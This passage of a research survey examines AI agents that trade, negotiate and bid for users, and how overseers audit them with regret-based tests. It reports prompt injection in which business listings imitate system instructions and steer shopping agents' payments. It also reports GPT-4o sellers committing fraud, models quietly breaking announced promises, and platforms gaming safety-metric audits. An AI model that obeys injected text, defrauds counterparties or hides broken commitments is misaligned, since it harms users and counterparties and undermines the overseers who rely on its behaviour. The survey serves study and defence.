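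When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. In the restaurant market, going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

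They also tended to accept the first offer they received. Between 60% and 100% of purchases went to the first offer, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it. This doesn't hurt the customer if the later offers are no better, but it gives businesses more reason to reply quickly than to improve their prices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it also helps explain why longer lists did harm, since an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

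The researchers then let some businesses plant false claims in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented numbers of satisfied customers and rumours of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other businesses planted text that imitated system instructions and ordered agents to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by either tactic. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the business that had written them.

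Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. They did instruct every agent to maximise the customer's gain. But an agent may also accept the first acceptable offer because its training gave it a tendency to finish tasks quickly.

### Bargaining

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues blame training for much of language models' weakness in negotiations. Suppliers train them to be open, agreeable and keen to reach agreement. Those habits lead an agent to reveal private information unprompted and to give way at the first sign of resistance.

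As a remedy, the researchers trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on six kinds of task, including haggling over second-hand goods, negotiating a job offer and scheduling meetings. The trained model scored 0.627 on average, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. When buying, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training.

Results from the three GPT models suggest that newer general-purpose models aren't automatically better delegates. This fits the explanation based on objectives, though bargaining practice improves skill as well as changing habits.

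*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use what they know about the other side. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The table shows the average results of 100 negotiations in each condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal.

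| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller showed no gain, and its loss could be due to chance. This is unexpected, because a seller who knows that the buyer cares most about the warranty should be able to offer a good one in return for a higher price.

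The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the information. They often identified the other side's priorities correctly early, then made concessions on them without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Deals were no more efficient when the agents had to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Cosentino and colleagues obtained similar results with DeepSeek-R1.

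A general eagerness to please can't fully explain this, because the same model made concessions as the seller but held back as the buyer. The model may lack the skill to plan several moves ahead. Hua and colleagues found that an agent's results were related to how well it predicted the counterpart's next action, but not to how well it inferred preferences.

A leaked budget might therefore cost a user little if the counterpart's agent is no better than these agents. But this is little protection, because the counterpart might be an experienced human or an agent trained to bargain.

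### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), language models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The employees' agents, each with a budget of $100, then haggled in a chat channel without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

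Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across the four versions, Opus on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Each person's instructions were the same whichever model they got, so the gap mostly reflects skill.

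The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Users see the deal their agent made but not the one a better agent would have made, so we can't rely on dissatisfied customers to reveal a weak agent.

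One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. It had worked out what kind of snowboard the user liked, but failed to recognize that the user didn't need another.

### Agents that cheat for their users

An agent can also serve its own user well at the other side's expense. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers, with memory of earlier rounds. Sellers aimed for profit and chose the quality of their goods and how to advertise them. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

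When only customer ratings restrained sellers, runs averaged 45.8 fraudulent sales, about 13% of all sales. The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8, and a buyer who proved the claim false received it minus a $1 fee. Fraudulent sales fell to an average of 14.0 per run, or 3% of the total. Buyers and honest trade both benefited, with total sales rising by 29% and sellers' profits also increasing.

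The deposit works by changing sellers' incentives, so it doesn't require sellers to become more honest or the platform to detect fraud itself. A seller who posts the deposit and cheats earns 6 dollars if the buyer doesn't challenge the sale and loses 2 dollars if the buyer does. If buyers challenge more than a quarter of such sales, cheating earns less on average than an honest high-quality sale.

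The design made fraud profitable, so it can't show how common fraud would be elsewhere. Each condition also had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between set-ups. In later tests, where sellers could exchange messages and the researchers injected news of financial trouble, ratings alone kept fraudulent sales below 10 per run. In one of those tests, which simulated a price war, the deposits reduced fraudulent sales only from 9.8 to 8.0.

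The fraud in this market matched the sellers' instructions and wasn't a failure of skill. Making the agents more loyal to their users wouldn't have prevented it, and might have made it worse.

Promises alone may not restrain such agents either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games where players announce an action and then choose one privately. The models departed from the announced action 56.6% of the time, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had written the announcements, and the models faced no penalty for breaking them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often an agent would break its own promises, though it does suggest that a user who wants to commit an agent to something needs more than the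 agent's statement.

### What users say and what they expect

There is little evidence on whether people instruct these agents strategically. In Project Deal, some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while one told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices.

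The number a user gives may therefore matter more than the tone. The influence of the opening price in the car negotiations also suggests this. But people with more valuable things to sell also ask for more. Anthropic didn't measure whether anyone misstated what an item was worth to them, and a pilot with 69 colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

Agents might also misreport on their own initiative. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this in systems that assign people to jobs or schools. The best known of these is deferred acceptance. Applicants apply in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps those it ranks highest, until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. An applicant can never gain by submitting a false ranking, yet only 45% to 55% of people submitted truthful ones in an earlier laboratory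 experiment. Under a variant that gives applicants better places but sometimes rewards lying, 65% to 70% were truthful.

Language models were considerably more truthful than people under both systems. Hoshino and colleagues had expected them to follow the incentives more closely than people, and so to be less truthful than people under the variant. The models weren't always more truthful under top trading cycles, another system that never rewards lying, than under the variant. This suggests that they mostly pass on the preferences they receive instead of working out whether a lie would help. If so, users who want to game such a system will have to find the lies that help them themselves.

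Even an honest user may leave out instructions that the agent needs, because people expect an agent to choose much as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied this expectation in 300 people in January 2025. Participants made choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned money for accurate predictions. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People who made unusual choices tended to expect unusual choices from the model.

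This misjudgement can lead people to delegate too much. He and colleagues show that it can even make users worse off when their agent improves. Suppose a user who neither delegates nor studies a decision loses 1 on average, and studying it would be worse than losing 1. The agent's choices are always off by 2.1, and the loss is the square of the error, 4.41. The user notices only half of the error, expects a loss of about 1.10 (1.05²) and does not delegate. The supplier then reduces the error to 1.9. The user now expects a loss of about 0.90, delegates and loses 3.61 instead of 1.

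GPT-4o had no information about the user in this experiment and had to answer without reasoning first, so a personalised agent might come closer to its user's wishes. He and colleagues still expect people to keep seeing their own tastes in the model even as models improve. In their data, people with more experience of AI tools predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than people with less.

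## What can an overseer of delegated agents measure and control?

The user, the platform that runs the market, or a regulator might check on a delegated agent. Each usually lacks information that another has.

| | Declared numbers | Bids or prices | Sales and payments | True values and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own | Often only summaries | Their own | Their own |
| Platform | Those entered in its own products | Everyone's | Everyone's | Unknown |
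| Regulator | If someone logs them | On demand | On demand | A plausible range |

The user knows what a sale is worth but usually can't see rivals' bids, so can't calculate what another bid would have won. The platform can rerun its auctions with different bids, but it doesn't know anyone's true value. A regulator can demand the platform's records but still has to estimate firms' costs.

### What a record of bids reveals

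Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, show how to estimate a bidder's value per click without assuming that the market has reached an equilibrium. They assume only that the bidder's regret is small. Suppose that holding some other bid throughout would have changed the number of clicks by ΔP and the total payment by ΔC. If a click is worth v and regret is at most ε, the switch can't have been worth more than ε, so

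v·ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

Every alternative bid gives one such constraint on v and ε. Here is a case with two alternatives.

| | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 100 | $200 |
| Low bid throughout | 60 | $80 |
| High bid throughout | 130 | $320 |

The low bid would have saved $120 and lost 40 clicks, so an agent with no regret must value a click at $3 or more. The high bid would have brought 30 more clicks for another $120, so the value can't exceed $4. If the agent's regret could be as high as $12 a day, the range widens to $2.70–$4.40.

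Some records don't fit any value unless the agent had regret. If the low bid had cost $40 and the high bid $290, the first constraint would require a value of at least $4 and the second a value of at most $3. Both can hold only if regret is at least about $17 a day, and at that level the value is $3.57. Nekipelov and colleagues similarly take as their best guess the value that requires the least regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

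They applied the method to one week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. In each account, the bids on almost 30% of the listings were consistent with some value and practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) uses the same approach in six markets and notes that, unlike methods that assume equilibrium, it can't identify a single value for each bidder.

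### The declared value or the true one?

Nekipelov and colleagues treat the bidder as a single decision-maker. But when a user instructs a learning agent, the bids reflect the agent's objective, so their method recovers what the user told the agent rather than what the user wants.

The firm that understated its cost in the quantity game declared a cost of 3/8, and its agent's output was exactly the best reply for a firm with that cost. An analyst would therefore infer a cost of 3/8 with zero regret and would find no sign of the lie in the record.

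The method may not even recover the declared number if the agent's formula isn't value minus payments. The agent with a target average cost of 10 dollars per conversion bought some conversions at 16 dollars each, so the analyst would conclude that a conversion is worth at least 16 dollars.

The gap between inferred and declared values is still useful for checking the supplier. If a user declares a value of 3 dollars to an agent that is supposed to maximise value minus payments, and the agent's bids imply a value of at least 4, the agent is bidding too much. But calculating the implied value requires rivals' bids and the auction rules. When the platform also supplies the agent, the platform holds the data needed to check it, and an outside auditor would have to obtain that data.

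### Auditing a pricing agent by its regret

Pricing algorithms can settle on high prices without the sellers communicating, but US law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there was an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing the prices instead. A seller passes if its prices are close to a best response to the market, as measured by swap regret, for some cost within the range the regulator finds plausible.

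The regulator works from data that the algorithm records while it is in use. Hartline and colleagues doubt that reading the code would help, because a regulator can infer little about a neural network's behaviour from its code. Trial runs could also mislead, since a seller might hide collusion during the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

Ordinary regret would be too lenient a test, as one of their examples shows. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are spread independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. In the example, both sellers charge 0.66, except that the first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.30.

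| First seller's prices | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| Best single price, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned the first seller more, so its ordinary regret is zero or less. Its swap regret is positive because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. On this definition, a seller that uses private information about buyers isn't colluding, but failing to use it profitably counts against the seller.

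The auditor needs each round's price and sales, and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among prices, to estimate sales at prices other than the one charged. If the algorithm picks a price 10% of the time, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by ten and counts zero in the others, which gives the right average. The 2024 audit required sellers to use every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by making the worst-case assumption that sales at an unused price would have been as high as at the next lower price the seller did use.

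The theoretical guarantee requires a huge amount of data. If an algorithm chooses among ten price levels up to 1 dollar and uses each at least 1% of the time, the 2025 formula requires about 170 billion rounds to pass sellers with a regret of 1 cent and fail those with a regret of 2 cents, each with 95% confidence. This is the worst case, and a million rounds produced informative estimates in a simulation by Hartline and colleagues. They still recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

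A seller that sets prices badly will fail the collusion test even if it has never colluded. The paper accepts this because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one.

The more troubling error is to pass a seller that should fail. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive level. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The researchers therefore want regulators to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market.

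They also suggest that pricing software could log the costs its users enter. Logging would catch software that charges too much for the cost it was given, but not a user who enters a false cost.

### Can agents that pass still produce high prices?

Arunachaleswaran and others showed in 2024 that a seller can lead a rival with low swap regret to high prices that benefit both, without threatening punishment. This seems to undermine the audit, but Hartline and colleagues reply that the leading seller would itself have high swap regret and fail it. If every seller passes, their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium.

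*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Two sellers with equal costs and low swap regret drive the price down to roughly their cost. The price can stay high if both have only low ordinary regret, and in some cases if one has low swap regret and the other has only low ordinary regret. These high-price results show that such learners exist, not that typical ones behave this way. With three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to bring the price down, so a regulator in this market wouldn't need every seller to meet that standard.

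The reply has another gap, because a correlated equilibrium can be bad for the other side of the market. In the second-price auctions where the losing agent stopped learning, the winner paid only about half the loser's value. Yet both bidders would pass an audit, because neither had appreciable swap regret. The winner was already winning almost every auction, and the loser couldn't have won at a profit.

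A regulator can also miss false declarations. The two price-setting firms that overstated their costs would both pass if the regulator found the declared cost plausible, because their agents set the best prices for that cost.

Failing the audit doesn't prove guilt either. In the up-then-down game, a regulator who punished high swap regret would punish the victim, because the exploited agent had high swap regret and the counterpart had none. The counterpart would not have done better by replacing either of its moves with the other in all the rounds where it used that move.

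### Testing an agent with different reports

An overseer can check more directly by giving the agent different instructions and watching what it does. Dube proposes this to estimate within-range regret, the most a user could gain by misreporting while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Calculating it exactly is generally impractical, so Dube samples the agent's responses to a range of reports and compares the payoffs.

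The number of bids or auctions a test needs depends on whether the tester knows how rivals bid. If the tester does, as in Dube's experiment with language models, 25 reports need only 25 bids, provided the agent answers consistently. Otherwise the tester has to measure the average payoff from each report. If payoffs vary between 0 and 1 dollar, measuring all 25 averages to within 1 cent with 95% confidence takes about 35,000 auctions per report under a standard statistical bound, or about 860,000 in total.

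Suppliers update their models often, but Dube argues that the sampling needed to keep an estimate current depends on how far the model drifts, not on how often it changes. If an update changes the average payoff from every report by at most δ, the best payoff and the honest payoff each move by at most δ, so the gap between them moves by at most 2δ. A supplier that has measured a gap of 3 cents and tolerates 5 can therefore make any number of updates without measuring the gap again, as long as no average payoff has moved by more than 1 cent since the test. It still has to measure the drift, which also takes some sampling.

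The test covers only the reports someone thought to try, so it can miss the most profitable lie. It also assumes that rivals don't change their behavior. An agent that ignores its user would get a perfect score, so an overseer should also check how well honest users do.

### Deciding what to delegate

A user often has only one number to judge by, such as last month's profit. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates four factors that affect it: individual and collective alignment, and individual and collective capability. Alignment is how closely preferences match, and capability is how well agents achieve what they prefer. The paper requires measures that allow any combination of the four.

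These failures need different remedies. The weaker model that undersold the broken bicycle had the right instructions but lacked skill, so a better model would help. The agent that kept only its average cost below a target was skilful but had the wrong objective, and a better model would still pursue that objective. In the prisoner's dilemma, both users do badly even when each agent matches its user's preferences perfectly and plays well. The users' interests conflict, so changing one agent alone will not fix the problem.

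Herrmann and colleagues consider how to decide when an agent's alignment is good enough. They say the user should consider the agent's accuracy and its reach (the options it can have and the situations it can get into) as well as its values. Disagreeing with an agent's choices isn't necessarily a reason for the user to keep a decision. In one of their examples, the user thinks rain is 50% likely and may face a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The agent always puts the chance at 60% or 40%, but the user believes these estimates are far too timid, and that rain is certain when the agent says 60% and impossible when it says 40%.

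If the bet costs 0.50, a user acting alone can expect only to break even. The agent would accept the bet only when rain was coming, for an average gain of 0.25. Delegating does not make the user worse off on average at any price. But if the bet cost 0.90, the agent would refuse it even on a day when the user would want to accept after hearing the agent's estimate of 60%.

The number and kinds of deals an agent can make can determine whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a shopkeeper makes 10 deals a month and gains 50 dollars on each, for a total of 500 dollars. An agent with a flawed objective gains only 40 dollars per deal but can make 30 deals, for a total of 1,200 dollars. If the agent can also sign large supply contracts, and on average one loses the shop 8,000 dollars every ten months, the average monthly gain falls to 400 dollars. The shopkeeper should delegate the ordinary deals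 but withhold the authority to sign supply contracts. To set this limit, the shopkeeper does not need to know how the agent learns, but does need some idea of where large losses could come from.

### When the audit becomes the target

An audit score is also a proxy objective, and a firm that wants to pass will optimise it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this in recommender systems, where such scores are increasingly treated as evidence of compliance under UK and EU online-safety rules. A platform can often keep showing a harmful post but change its caption, thumbnail or wording so that the auditor's detector rates it as safer.

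In one constructed example, a platform chooses among four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an original version and a reworded one that does the same harm but gets a much lower score. The platform maximises its own benefit while keeping the average score below a limit.

| Limit on the average score | Harmful share, scoring each version separately | Harmful share, after the repair |
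|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The repair gives every version of an item the highest score that any version received, so rewording no longer helps. It also limits the harm that a platform that passes can do. If every harmful item has at least one version that scores 0.85 or more, an average score of 0.20 means that at most 0.20/0.85, about 24%, of what users see is harmful.

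That guarantee depends on the auditor grouping versions correctly. A platform could concentrate all its recommendations on one harmful version that the auditor had mistakenly labelled harmless. If the detector misses every version of a harmful item, the limit is useless. Burnat and Davidson tested the repair only on synthetic data, and their model excludes the possibility that platforms invent new kinds of rewording or lobby over the rules.

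Their repair uses the worst case, whereas the pricing audit uses whichever plausible cost gives a seller the lowest regret. Using the highest regret would stop sellers from using an inflated cost to pass, but it would also fail honest sellers. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, a competitive first seller charges 0.50. At an assumed cost of 0.3, that price has a regret of about 0.010, which is above the threshold of 0.006. Treating the two versions of a post alike is fair because they do the same harm, but firms with different costs should charge different prices.

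### Which gaming would each check reveal?

The checks in the table use declared values and costs, except the first, which infers them.

| Check | User misinforms the agent | Counterpart exploits the agent | Supplier favours itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the value from bids | Only if the true value is known | No | Yes, if the agent bids above the declared value |
| Ordinary regret | No | No, if measured over the whole period | Only if the agent bids badly |
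| Swap regret | No | In some games | Only if the agent bids badly |
| Try different reports | Shows whether lying would pay if rivals didn't react | No | Yes, unless the agent ignores reports |

Swap regret exposes the manipulation in the up-then-down game but not in the free-then-expensive auction, where the agent had only two bids. A user could detect the manipulation in the auction by measuring regret over shorter periods. If the item is always worth 1/2 to the buyer, the agent's regret is zero overall but 300 over the last 600 rounds. A sudden rise in regret gives the user a reason to pause the agent, though it doesn't prove exploitation, because prices also rise for ordinary reasons.

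None of the four checks would detect a platform that raises its reserve price to match an advertiser's bid. Given the new reserve, no other bid would do better than the agent's. The advertiser can test for this without the platform's records by temporarily lowering its declared value. If the platform runs an honest second-price auction and competition stays the same, a lower bid loses the expensive conversions but doesn't change the price of the cheap ones. If the cheap ones also get cheaper, the reserve may be following the bid, although a change in rival agents' bids could also explain the drop.

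False declarations are the hardest to detect, because the agent acts on them as given and all the records are consistent with them. A regulator would need evidence from outside the market, such as a firm's accounts, to compare with what the firm told its agent. A platform could instead choose rules that leave users little to gain from lying, such as first-price auctions when mean-based agents are bidding for a single item.
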